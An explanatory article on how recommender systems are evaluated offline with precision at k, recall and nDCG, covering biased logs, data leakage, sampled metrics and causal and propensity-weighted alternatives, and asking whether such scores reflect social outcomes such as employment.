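# Precision at k, recall and the social effects of recommender systems

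## What do precision at k and recall measure?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed or vacancies on a job site. Catalogues can contain millions of items and people look at only a few of them, so the order determines much of what they see. Anyone who builds a new recommender has to show that it improves on the old one. In published studies, researchers usually test this without showing anyone the new system's recommendations. They take a log of past behaviour, hide part of it, and count how many of the hidden choices each system places near the top of its list. Precision at k and recall at k turn that count into a score.

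These scores influence the direction of research on recommender systems. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, an introduction for search specialists, compare evaluation methods to the fitness function in evolution, because whatever scores well gets developed further. But a recommender can also affect who finds work, or how people feel about those who vote differently, and a log of clicks doesn't record either effect.

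### From a log to a test

Precision at k and recall are calculated from a log of interactions. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026), a survey of 517 papers, defines an interaction as any recorded event that links a user to an item. The survey's notation is (u, i, τ), where u is the user, i is the item and τ is anything else the platform stored, such as the time or whether the event was a click or a purchase. Some events, such as five-star ratings, record an opinion directly, but researchers now work mostly with views, clicks and purchases and infer preferences from them. Logs of this kind contain almost no negative evidence, because a missing interaction may mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it.

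The recommender learns a function from the log that gives every pair of user and item a number, and it recommends the items with the highest numbers. Collaborative filtering uses the choices of other users with similar records. Content-based filtering recommends items similar to those the user chose before, and commercial systems usually combine the two. For scoring purposes, any of these systems is a black box that outputs a ranked list.

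To test a recommender, the experimenter splits the log of user interactions into training data, which the recommender learns from, and test data, which is held out until scoring. Many experimenters also set aside validation data for choosing a model's settings. For each user, the recommender then ranks items that are missing from that user's training data. The experimenter compares the top k items, often the top 10 or 20, with the held-out items that the user interacted with.

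The log can be divided in several ways, and the recommender's task depends on which is used. Mancino and colleagues classified 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset and found that 57% used a random split and 27% a chronological one. After a random split, the training data can contain events that happened later than the ones the recommender has to predict. The recommender may learn that a film became a hit and then "predict" that a user watched it early on. A good score on such a test shows skill at filling gaps in a record rather than at forecasting. Experimenters also choose whether the system ranks the whole catalogue or only a small sample that includes the held-out items. Castells and Jannach report that this choice can change which system scores highest.

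### The formulas, with an example

Write H for the set of a user's held-out items and L for the top k items on the list. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, give the standard definitions:

precision at k = (number of items in both L and H) / k

recall at k = (number of items in both L and H) / (number of items in H)

Suppose a job site has logged 20 vacancies that one user opened. The experimenter gives the recommender 16 of them and holds out 4. The recommender returns 5 vacancies, including 2 of the 4 held out. Precision at 5 is therefore 2/5, or 0.40, and recall at 5 is 2/4, or 0.50.

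The highest possible precision and recall depend on how many held-out items a user has. In this example, a perfect list would contain all 4 held-out vacancies but have a precision of only 0.80, because there is no fifth one to find. Tamm and colleagues point out that recall cannot reach 1 for a user with more than k held-out items. A score of 0.40 therefore means little by itself. Researchers use such scores to compare systems on the same split of the same data.

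Precision and recall also ignore the order of items within the top k. The usual remedy is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives more credit to hits nearer the top. In its common yes-or-no form, a hit at rank r earns 1 / log₂(r + 1), which comes to 1 at the first position, 0.63 at the second and 0.39 at the fifth. Adding up the credits gives the discounted cumulative gain, DCG, and dividing by the best total that any list of length k could have reached gives the final score:

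nDCG at k = DCG at k / (highest possible DCG at k)

With 4 held-out vacancies and a list of 5, the best possible list has hits at ranks 1 to 4 and a DCG of 2.56. The score for the same two hits depends on their ranks, as follows.

| Ranks of the two hits | Precision at 5 | Recall at 5 | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

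Moving the two vacancies from the bottom of the list to the top doubles nDCG but doesn't change precision at k or recall. The logarithm in nDCG represents a guess that people read from the top and that fewer of them reach each position further down.

nDCG is more refined than precision and recall, but people agree less on what it means. Tamm and colleagues fed one fixed set of film recommendations, cut off at 20, into ten software libraries. All ten returned a precision of 0.058 and a recall of 0.096. Their nDCG values ranged from 0.08 to 0.463 because the libraries weighted ratings differently and used different logarithm bases, and one didn't divide by the ideal ranking's score. Definitions also differ between papers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes the ideal ranking as the list's own hits moved to the top. Taken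 literally, that rule would give the list in the last row of the table a perfect 1, even though it misses half the held-out vacancies.

The library comparison also gives a sense of how large these numbers usually are. A precision at 20 of 0.058 means an average of a little over one hit per list, and fewer than half of the users in that test had any hits.

A popular variant of the test holds out exactly one item per user. Mancino and colleagues found this "leave-one-out" design in about 36% of their pairings. Recall at k is then either 0 or 1 for each user, and its average is the share of users whose hidden item made the list. Precision at k is always recall divided by k, so it adds no information. A recall at 10 of 0.30 means that 30% of users had their hidden item in the top 10. For the other 70%, the score does not distinguish a list of near misses from a useless one.

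Studies of any design normally report the mean score over users. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, object that a mean treats users as interchangeable. A recommender that finds half of each user's held-out items has an average recall of 0.50, and so does one that finds all of them for half the users and none for the rest. If the badly served half were, say, older job-seekers, the average would not show it. The score also leaves out the people who supply the items, such as employers whose vacancies never appear in the list.

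### Offline evaluation, user studies and online experiments

All the evaluation described so far is offline, meaning that researchers score a recommender on logged behaviour without showing its lists to anyone. They have two other methods, user studies and online experiments. In a user study, they recruit participants, show them recommendations under controlled conditions, and ask about things a log does not contain, such as satisfaction or trust. In an online experiment, usually called an A/B test, a live platform randomly assigns users to the current recommender or a new one and compares what they do.

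Castells and Jannach distinguish offline from online evaluation by when the data are collected. An online experiment collects feedback from people after they have received recommendations, whereas offline test data exist before the recommender has produced anything. A single project can use both kinds of evaluation along with a user study. Beel (2015) used all three in *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* to assess a tool that suggests academic papers. The online evaluation covered 430,893 recommendations shown to 4,700 users.

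Few researchers can work on that scale. An online experiment needs a live platform with many users, typically runs for weeks, and exposes some of those users to a version that may be worse. User studies are slow and tend to be small. An offline comparison needs a downloaded dataset and a computer, and another team can repeat it on the same data. No users are exposed to the settings being tested, so an experimenter can try hundreds of them. Mancino and colleagues cite a review by Eva Zangerle and Christine Bauer in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation. Companies also use it, mainly to decide which ideas to test online.

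Offline evaluation is safe because nobody receives the new recommender's lists, so they cannot change what anybody does. This is also its main limitation, because the data contain no effects of the new recommender to measure. An online experiment can observe such effects, although companies mostly use it to track clicks, viewing time, sales and whether customers stay.

### From judges to logs

Precision and recall are older than recommender systems and come from document retrieval, the field behind search engines. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues ran what became known as the Cranfield experiments, which used the precision and recall of keyword searches to compare methods of indexing research papers. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) explains that this approach replaced more expensive user studies by having expert assessors judge whether documents were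 relevant to a set of topics fixed in advance. Gerard Salton's work on the SMART retrieval system continued the practice through the 1970s, and in the 1990s the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) standardized it with shared test collections.

Early recommender systems such as GroupLens, which suggested news items in 1994, predicted the rating a user would give, and researchers measured the error in that prediction. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, used the same approach. During the 2000s and 2010s, researchers came to think that the order of the list matters more than the exact rating, and they adopted precision at k and recall from information retrieval.

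Recommender research took these metrics from information retrieval but not the assessors who judged relevance. An assessor can decide whether a paper on wing design answers a query about wing design, since most people would agree, but nobody can decide for a stranger whether a song suits them. So test data from the users themselves, as Castells and Jannach put it, "play the role of relevance judgments". The formulas stayed the same, but a hit no longer means that an assessor examined a document and called it relevant, as it did in the Cranfield tests. A held-out click shows only that a user picked something from what the platform displayed, which biases the data towards items the old system favoured.

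The meaning of a miss changed even more. In the job example, the three vacancies that count as errors may include one that the user would gladly have applied for but never saw. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* describes the held-out items as a proxy for true preferences, which no one has observed. It proposes bringing back the judge, using a language model in that role. The proxy can be weak. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used film data to compare rankings of systems based on the log with rankings based on 51 users' stated interest. For the target they cared about most, agreement was at most 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

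*A Connection-Centric Survey of Recommender Systems Research*, by Perugini, Gonçalves and Fox, first posted in 2002 and later revised, called precision, recall and the whole train-and-test approach "inadequate for algorithm evaluation from a social perspective". In their account, recommendation is a social process, as when a friend who knows your taste suggests a dish, and software that imitates it works by connecting people. A purely mathematical measure of accuracy leaves out that process, along with whether users can understand a recommendation and believe it.

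The early critics favoured user studies. As a compromise that needed fewer resources, they described a measure by Batul Mirza, Benjamin Keller and Naren Ramakrishnan, which counts the people an algorithm connects. In its simplest version, two people count as connected if they have rated the same film. This describes the dataset, and the two people may never hear of each other. The critics identified the gap correctly, though they did not have employment or polarization in mind, and the substitute they described could still be computed from a log.

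More than twenty years later, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, argue that practice has changed little. The title is a response to a 2011 blog post in which Xavier Amatriain accused the field of building on statistical mistakes. They write that nDCG, precision and recall have replaced rating error, but "the fundamental logic of dataset optimization remains". They cite a review of papers about evaluation published from 2017 to 2022. Of those papers, 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Measures of diversity or fairness remain rare.

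Their paper is a polemic, which they call a provocation. Mancino and colleagues find that splitting data by time has become more common since about 2016, though part of that rise may only reflect the growth of research on predicting a user's next click. A stricter split makes the test reflect more accurately what the recommender could have known, but it doesn't change what counts as success. Said and colleagues object to that standard because it rewards a model for finding items that the user had already found somehow, when a recommender is meant to help people find something better.

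## What would have to be true for an offline score to stand for a social outcome?

Researchers often measure one thing in place of another, and this works when the two rise and fall together. Recall at k could stand for employment if job recommenders with higher recall also helped more people find work. To check that, researchers would have to define a recommender's effect on employment.

Take a job site that is deciding whether to replace its recommender. For each user i, let Yᵢ(new) be the outcome if the site gives the new recommender to everyone, and let Yᵢ(old) be the outcome over the same period if it keeps the old one. Y might be 1 for a user who has a job six months later and 0 for a user who doesn't. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two averages:

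effect of the new recommender = average of Yᵢ(new) − average of Yᵢ(old)

If 43% of users would have a job under the new recommender and 41% under the old one, the effect is 2 percentage points. Nobody can observe both percentages for the same people at the same time, so an experiment has to estimate the effect by comparing groups.

Recall contains no such comparison. It counts the overlap between a list that nobody received and a record of choices that users made without the new recommender. Subtracting one system's recall from another's gives a difference in overlap with that record. Getting from there to a difference in employment takes a chain of five assumptions:

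1. The log shows what the user wanted.
2. Getting it is good for the user.
3. Showing it causes a choice that would not otherwise have happened.
4. Effects on individuals add up to the effect on the group.
5. The relation between score and outcome survives deployment.

A site choosing between two recommenders only needs to know which one leads to the better social outcome, so errors that affect both equally don't matter. But an error at any link in the chain from offline score to social outcome can favour one system, and strong evidence for the other links doesn't correct it.

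### What people chose and what they wanted

The film data of Parajuli and colleagues are relevant to whether a log shows what users wanted. For lists of 10 films, log-based rankings of systems agreed only weakly with rankings based on stated interest, at most 0.29. Agreement rose to up to 0.43 for the top 100. Log-based tests may therefore be better at identifying systems that put good films somewhere in a long list than systems that put them at the top. The system that did best on stated interest in the top 10 came 40th on the log-based test that agreed best with the stated-interest ranking.

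The same researchers also used data from Kuaishou, a short-video app, that records viewing for 99.6% of all possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. They ranked systems on an ordinary, less complete log and then on the nearly complete one. The correlation between the two rankings was negative under every design they tried, from −0.17 to −0.59, so systems that scored well on the ordinary log tended to score badly on the nearly complete one.

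The dataset may partly explain such a consistent reversal. Parajuli and colleagues point out that some of their models treated viewing time as a rating, and that the data could not be split by time. They did not separate these causes. Both rankings are also based on viewing, so comparing them shows how much gaps in the log distort a ranking, but not whether people wanted the videos they watched.

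Even a complete record of behaviour would not answer that question. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and copes by buying only a few small bags. The pantry learns that Doritos always get eaten, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are accurate and would score well on a held-out test, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

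They call a problem an inversion problem when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, but the data contain only behaviour. Solving it means working backwards from the behaviour to the state that produced it. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine commander knows only how long sound takes to return and needs physics to turn that time into a distance. Clicks need a similar conversion, though this is easier to miss because a click already looks like a preference. People also click out of habit or on impulse, and predicting their clicks more accurately doesn't reveal which clicks those were, so more data of the same kind can't solve the problem.

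This difficulty also arises outside recommenders. Software trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what radiologists write, including their mistakes, which may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift, according to research cited by Kleinberg et al. The difficulty disappears if the recorded behaviour is itself the goal, so a company that wants only engagement can treat recommendation as a prediction problem.

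Kleinberg et al. think partial solutions are possible. A platform can survey a small sample of users about what they would choose on reflection, then apply the answers to similar users and items. It can also compare quick actions, such as clicking, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end. Search engines already correct for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top. All of these methods need a theory of behaviour or extra data, which hits on held-out items don't provide.

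*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) treats a job application as evidence only that applying seemed worthwhile, not of how much the person stood to gain. The paper found that the resulting gap was modest.

### Choices that would have happened anyway

Users reached every held-out item without the new recommender, so recommending one counts as a hit even if the recommendation would change nothing. A recommendation could make the most difference for useful items that the user never came across, but these count as misses.

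Recall has some bearing on how a new recommender compares with the old one. If the old recommender led the user to the held-out item and the new one leaves it out, the user may no longer choose it. An ordinary log doesn't show which held-out items the user found through the old recommender.

An invented example shows how far an offline score and a social outcome can diverge. A job site has 100 users, each with one held-out vacancy that they would find by searching. Systems A and B each recommend 10 vacancies per user. System A recommends the held-out vacancy to 60 users and system B to 30. The other recommendations include some suitable vacancies that users would never have found on their own. Users apply for 2 of these under system A and 12 under system B.

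| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Clicks on suitable recommendations | 62 | 42 |
| Additional useful choices | 2 | 12 |

A has twice the recall, but B causes six times as many additional choices. The offline test scores all 14 additional choices from the two systems as misses. Deploying both systems and counting clicks wouldn't correct the ranking either. If users click on every suitable vacancy they see, A gets 62 clicks and B only 42, because the clicks include vacancies that users would have found anyway. B's advantage appears only when users of each system are compared with similar users who receive no recommendations. The numbers are made up, so they show only that such a reversal is possible.

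*Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of precision that counts the additional choices. For each user and item, it subtracts the outcome without a recommendation from the outcome with one. The result is 1 if the recommendation causes a choice, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if it prevents a choice. The average over the top k items is "causal precision at k". In the example, it is 2/1,000 for system A and 12/1,000 for system B, assuming that no recommendation prevents a choice. Ordinary precision uses only the choices that users actually made. The paper notes an exception for cases such as advertising, where a person can click only on what the system shows. The outcome without a recommendation is then always 0, so clicks do measure the effect on clicking.

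Someone shopping for winter clothes may click on a hat recommended beside a pair of gloves, but might have searched for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used nine months of visits to Amazon by 2.1 million people to estimate how many clicks recommendations cause. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat, so that any extra clicks on those recommendations could not come from a general rise in interest in the recommended products. Across more than 4,000 products with such jumps, they estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

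That estimate covers page views rather than purchases, and products with sudden surges may attract unusual visitors. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Belluf and colleagues randomly gave recommendations to, or withheld them from, 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. By simple click counts, mostly from other sites, recommenders account for about 10–30% of activity.

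Spotify's results are more favourable to recommenders. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used data from people for whom Spotify had randomly withheld recommendations. They used this data to estimate who would play an item unprompted, such as a fan who checks an artist's new releases every week. A model trained only to predict plays favours such fans because their plays are the easiest to predict. In a test on millions of users, a system using these estimates stopped recommending items to people who were likely to find them anyway. It showed 7.1% fewer recommendations, and listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant.

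Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were already reaching people who would not have found the content otherwise. The experiment doesn't establish that figure. Spotify set the cut-off partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations, so the remaining 7% partly reflects that target. The 93% may also include recommendations that listeners ignored, which caused no listening. Their explanation for the high share is still plausible. Spotify's home screen is one of the few places where people come across unfamiliar artists, whereas visitors to a page about gloves are already shopping for winter clothes. How often a recommendation changes a choice seems to depend on how else people could have found the item.

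Logged data can contain the missing comparison if a platform plans for it. Netflix chooses some of what it displays partly at random and records the probability of each choice. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose by removing a row of titles from its homepage. They compared their estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows, and the estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured losses. So the problem lies with recall and with ordinary datasets, which lack such probabilities, not with logs in general. However, the outcome here was engagement. To do the same for employment, a job site would also have to find out which of its users later had jobs.

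### From one user to everyone

The effect is the difference in outcomes between a world where everyone has the new recommender and one where everyone has the old one. Testing the new recommender on a few users and multiplying the benefit per user by the number of all users gives the right total only if people don't affect each other's outcomes. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they clearly occur among job-seekers, since only one applicant can fill each vacancy.

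Some social outcomes, such as equal access, are differences between groups, which an average over all users can hide. Suppose a new job recommender raises employment by 2 percentage points among younger users and lowers it by 2 points among older users, and the two groups are the same size. The average effect is zero, but the gap between the groups has changed by 4 points. Measuring equal access therefore requires calculating the effect separately for each group. Recall averaged over all users cannot show differences between groups, even if it tracks each person's benefit perfectly.

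Deployment can change the behaviour that the score relied on. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites Wagner and colleagues' argument that algorithmic systems reshape the things they are supposed to measure. On a job site, employers might rewrite their adverts to suit the new ranking, and users might search less once they came to rely on it. The relation between clicks and good matches in last year's log could then weaken. Parajuli and colleagues argue more generally that an offline test, even with complete and unbiased data, could miss the effects of the interface, feedback between users and the system, and long-term satisfaction.

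### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and have developed ways to check their measurements. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) bring these methods to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call the thing of interest a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers its operationalization. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful measurements of the construct, and any claim of validity needs an argument to support it.

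One example comes from American healthcare. Some providers use software to pick the patients with the greatest need for programmes that offer extra care, but many of the models predict future costs instead. Patients with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, and that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed this, because the model should have been predicting need.

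Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from success on held-out data, which computer scientists usually test. A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts something that is related to the construct but played no part in the measurement. To test this for recall as a measure of a job recommender's social value, researchers would score several recommenders offline, deploy them to comparable groups, and check whether the recommenders with higher recall led to more employment. High recall on another dataset would not be evidence of predictive validity.

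Another check is convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct. Parajuli and colleagues ran this check when they compared log-based rankings with denser feedback. The check works only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that tools for predicting reoffending may agree because they all use arrests to stand for crimes. Recall and click counts can agree for a similar reason. In the invented example, both rank system A first because both include choices people would have made anyway.

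The results of these checks apply to a particular use. Recall might be a reasonable measure for a company that wants to predict which job vacancies people will open, but a poor one for an employment agency that wants to get people hired.

### The McNamara fallacy

Jannach and Bauer (2020) argue in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that recommender research has come to rely on accuracy scores because they are easy to obtain. The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of basing decisions only on quantitative measures, especially convenient ones. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War, who is said to have relied too heavily on what was easy to count.

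Of the 117 recommender papers that Jannach and Bauer examined from two major AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92% relied exclusively on offline experiments. At RecSys, the field's own conference, almost three in four did. The pattern persists in at least some areas. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveyed research on lists that reflect the mix of a user's past tastes and found that 88% of studies used offline evaluation, 8% ran user studies, and only one paper reported an online experiment.

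Jannach and Bauer report that researchers at conferences readily accept the limits of offline evaluation but explain that they have no real system to test on, or that user studies are difficult. Offline papers can also be easier to publish, because reviewers seldom question a standard procedure. Jannach and Bauer want researchers to begin with the purpose of a recommender and choose measurements to suit it. For a music service that depends on subscriptions, offline accuracy might help to assess whether the software picks songs that a listener will like, but it wouldn't show whether listeners renew.

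*Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) suggests that much research on offline accuracy "may be almost entirely worthless in practice". Heavy use of a convenient measure doesn't prove that its results are wrong. The claim would be true only if gains in offline scores seldom carried over to real users, which experiments would have to test.

### Relevance as a filter

Jannach and Bauer still call the ability to predict relevance "an important ingredient" of any successful recommender, and there is a good argument for this. People ignore lists that don't interest them, and a vacancy that a job-seeker ignores can't lead to a job. The effect of a recommendation on a choice is the probability that the user chooses the item with the recommendation minus the probability without it. The second probability can't be negative, so the effect can't be larger than the first. Any benefit is therefore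 close to zero if the user is very unlikely to choose the item even when the system recommends it.

An item must be relevant for a recommendation to affect whether someone chooses it, but recommending the most relevant item may have little effect. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of a shopper who, without any recommendation, has a 90% chance of buying bottled water and a 20% chance of buying an energy drink. Recommending the water can add at most 10 percentage points, while recommending the energy drink could add up to 80. A conventional recommender would still put the water first if the shopper was more likely to buy it.

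This supports using offline scores as a first filter. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes offline evaluation as a phase that can remove weaker models before researchers pay for user studies or online tests. A job recommender that sends nursing vacancies to welders will probably have very low recall, so researchers can reject it without testing it on real job-seekers.

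However, the argument is about how users would respond to an item if they saw it, and recall measures whether they had already chosen it, so a strict filter can reject good systems. In the invented example, requiring a recall of at least 0.50 would eliminate system B. In the film data, the two systems that did best on stated interest never ranked higher than 22nd on any of the log-based tests, so a filter that kept the top 20 would have dropped both. It would have kept the next three on stated interest, which also ranked near the top on the log. A lenient filter that removes only obvious failures is easier to defend than one that keeps only the top few systems, but neither justifies ranking the remaining systems by recall.

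The premise that an ignored list changes nothing also does not always hold. If the old recommender was helping people find work, replacing it with one they ignore could leave some of them unemployed. And some social effects do not require a recorded choice. A job-seeker has to apply for a vacancy to benefit from it, but someone who scrolls past a series of hostile political headlines may come to think worse of the other side without clicking on any of them.

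## Do offline scores predict how a recommender performs once people use it?

It takes months to find out whether a job recommender has helped anyone find work. Clicks arrive within minutes and sites already record them, so it's much easier to check whether the recommenders with the highest recall also get the most clicks after deployment. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because recall is usually calculated from clicks too. If an offline score can't predict clicks, there is little reason to trust it to predict employment.

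Results vary widely between studies. In product search at Amazon, the best offline metrics correctly predicted which of two ranking systems was better up to 97% of the time. On a Swiss news site, the method with the best offline score did worst with live readers. This is partly because the logged user data behind offline scores can favour one system over another for reasons unrelated to how people would respond to their lists.

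### How a log distorts the score

Suppose a job site's old recommender mostly showed nurses vacancies at large hospitals. If a new recommender ranks a small clinic first, that counts as a miss because nurses never saw the clinic's advert. Another recommender that lists the same large hospitals as before scores hits, although it may be no better. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Whether a choice appears in the log depends on what the platform displayed as well as on what the user liked. The gaps therefore don't affect all systems equally.

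Jeunen (2019), in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*, points out that the bias against a new system grows as its lists differ more from the old ones. If only half of the new recommendations also appeared in the old lists, users had a chance to respond to only half of them. Jeunen suggests dividing the score by this overlap. A record of what each user saw would also help to distinguish items they disliked from items they didn't know about. Ignoring a vacancy once means little, but somebody who has scrolled past it twenty times is probably not interested.

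The distortion may be very large. In tests by Parajuli and colleagues, the best system had an nDCG at 10 of 0.67 on nearly complete data from Kuaishou. On the ordinary log, which lacks about 84% of the user-video pairs, its nDCG at 20 rounded to zero. The missing pairs are one of several possible causes of this difference.

Popular items are also over-represented in the log, partly because platforms display them more often, so a system can get many hits by recommending the same bestsellers to everyone. One remedy is to multiply each hit by p^(−β), where p is the item's relative popularity and β sets the strength of the penalty for popularity. With β = 0, this is ordinary recall. With β = 0.3, a hit on an item with 100 times as many clicks as another counts about a quarter as much. Choosing the right value of β requires information beyond the log.

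Offline tests can also let a recommender learn from data recorded after the choice it has to predict. This happens with random splits and with the common design that holds out each user's last interaction. Suppose Ann stopped using a film site in 2015, Ben used it from 2013 to 2018, and Carl joined in 2017. Ann and Ben liked the same older films, and Ben and Carl liked the same newer ones. Collaborative filtering may then treat Ann and Carl as similar and recommend Ann a film from 2017 when it is supposed to predict what she chose in 2015.

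This is a form of data leakage, the use of information in training that would not be available when the system makes its predictions. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured its effects on four recommenders, using ten years of data on films, local businesses, music and electronics. In one set of tests, they took users whose last interaction fell in the fifth year, trained the systems on data up to that year, then added later years one at a time. All four systems recommended items that had not yet appeared when those users made their last interactions. Such items were very rare for films but made up about a fifth of all recommendations in one test on electronics.

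Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it, because a recommended item from the future can never be a hit. In tests by Ji and colleagues, adding future data changed nDCG at 20 by −36% to +90%, depending on the system and dataset. The order of the four systems also changed, with no consistent pattern. Ji and colleagues also cite a review of 85 papers from 2017 to 2019, of which only about 12% avoided the problem by splitting the data at a fixed date.

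The order of rows in a data file can affect offline scores. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) examined a popular set of 10 million film ratings in which about 27% of events share a time stamp with another event by the same user. The file lists each user's films by item number, so two people who rated the same films in different orders can appear to have watched them in the same order, and a recommender can learn this artificial order. When Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of a neural network that models order, its recall at 5 fell by 26%, more than on any of the six other datasets they tested. Someone unaware of the sorting would conclude that viewing order is unusually informative for films.

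### Scoring against a sample of items

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes computing time, so many researchers rank each held-out item against a small random sample instead. This can reverse the order of systems. Krichene and Rendle show this with three invented recommenders in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*. Each recommender ranks 10,000 items in five test cases, each with one held-out item. The table compares recall at 10 on the full catalogue with its average when the held-out item is ranked against only 99 random items.

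| System | Ranks of the five held-out items | Recall at 10, full catalogue | Recall at 10, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 4,482, 8,437, 9,266 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Only system C places a held-out item where a user might see it, yet system A gets a perfect score on the sample. A ranks its held-out items 100th, behind about 1% of the other items. A random sample of 99 items will include, on average, one of those higher-ranked items, so the held-out item usually ends up near the top of the sample. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is a bias and doesn't average out.

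Hidasi and Czapp found similar reversals with real systems. On one shopping dataset, one model's recall at 20 was 8.1% higher than another's on the full catalogue, but 4.7% lower with 100 sampled items. They also question the need for sampling, since they ranked about 173,000 items for each of 887,000 test cases in under three and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

Researchers who must sample can scale the rank back up. If the held-out item comes in at rank s against m sampled items from a catalogue of n, the estimate of its true rank is:

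estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1) / m

An item that ranks second against 99 items sampled from a catalogue of 10,000 gets an estimated full-catalogue rank of 102, well outside the top 10. Krichene and Rendle report that such corrections identify the true order of systems more often, though the scores vary more from one sample to the next. Other researchers later developed better estimators, but Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* that the remaining error can be substantial when k is small, as it usually is for lists that people see. Sampling more items also helped in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), bringing the rankings of systems closer to the full-catalogue ranking.

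All these comparisons use the full-catalogue score as the correct one, although it comes from the same incomplete log. Parajuli and colleagues checked both kinds of score against people's stated interest in films. Scores from samples of 1,000 films that favoured popular titles were slightly better than full-catalogue scores at predicting which systems had the best top 10 (correlations of 0.29 and 0.26), but much worse for the top 100 (0.18 against 0.43). Sampling may sometimes offset a bias in the log, but nobody could have known in advance that it would help for the top 10 and not for the top 100.

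### Inverse propensity weighting

If researchers know how likely the old recommender was to display each item, they can correct for uneven exposure. The old recommender is the logging policy, since it decided what users saw while the platform was collecting data. Estimating from its log how a different recommender would perform is known as off-policy evaluation. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the probability of display. Each logged response gets a weight:

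weight = (probability that the new recommender displays the item) / (probability that the old one displayed it)

The estimate for the new recommender is an average over all n displays in the log:

estimated reward per display = (1/n) × sum of (weight × reward)

The reward is usually 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities can depend on the user and the situation.

A hypothetical news site shows each visitor one story. Over 1,000 visits, its old recommender picked a popular story with probability 0.50 and a niche story with probability 0.05, and showed other stories the rest of the time. The site's editors want to know how many clicks they would get by showing everyone the popular story or everyone the niche one. Under either plan, the chosen story's new probability is 1, so the weight is 1 divided by that story's old probability.

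| | Popular story | Niche story |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability of display | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Displays in 1,000 visits | 500 | 50 |
| Clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Weight of each click | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated clicks if all 1,000 visitors saw it | 100 | 200 |

A click on the niche story gets ten times the weight because the story had a tenth of the exposure. The popular story has five times as many clicks in the log, but the niche story would get twice as many if everyone saw both. This matches the click rates among visitors who saw each story, which were 10% for the popular story and 20% for the niche one.

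Under mild assumptions, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far off, because one more click on the niche story would add 20 to its total, while one more on the popular story would add 2. If the true click rates are 20% and 10%, the typical error in this example is about 6 percentage points for the niche story and 1.4 for the popular one. An item with a display probability of 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000, so a few chance clicks could decide the comparison. Researchers often cap the weights, which makes the estimates more stable but reintroduces some bias.

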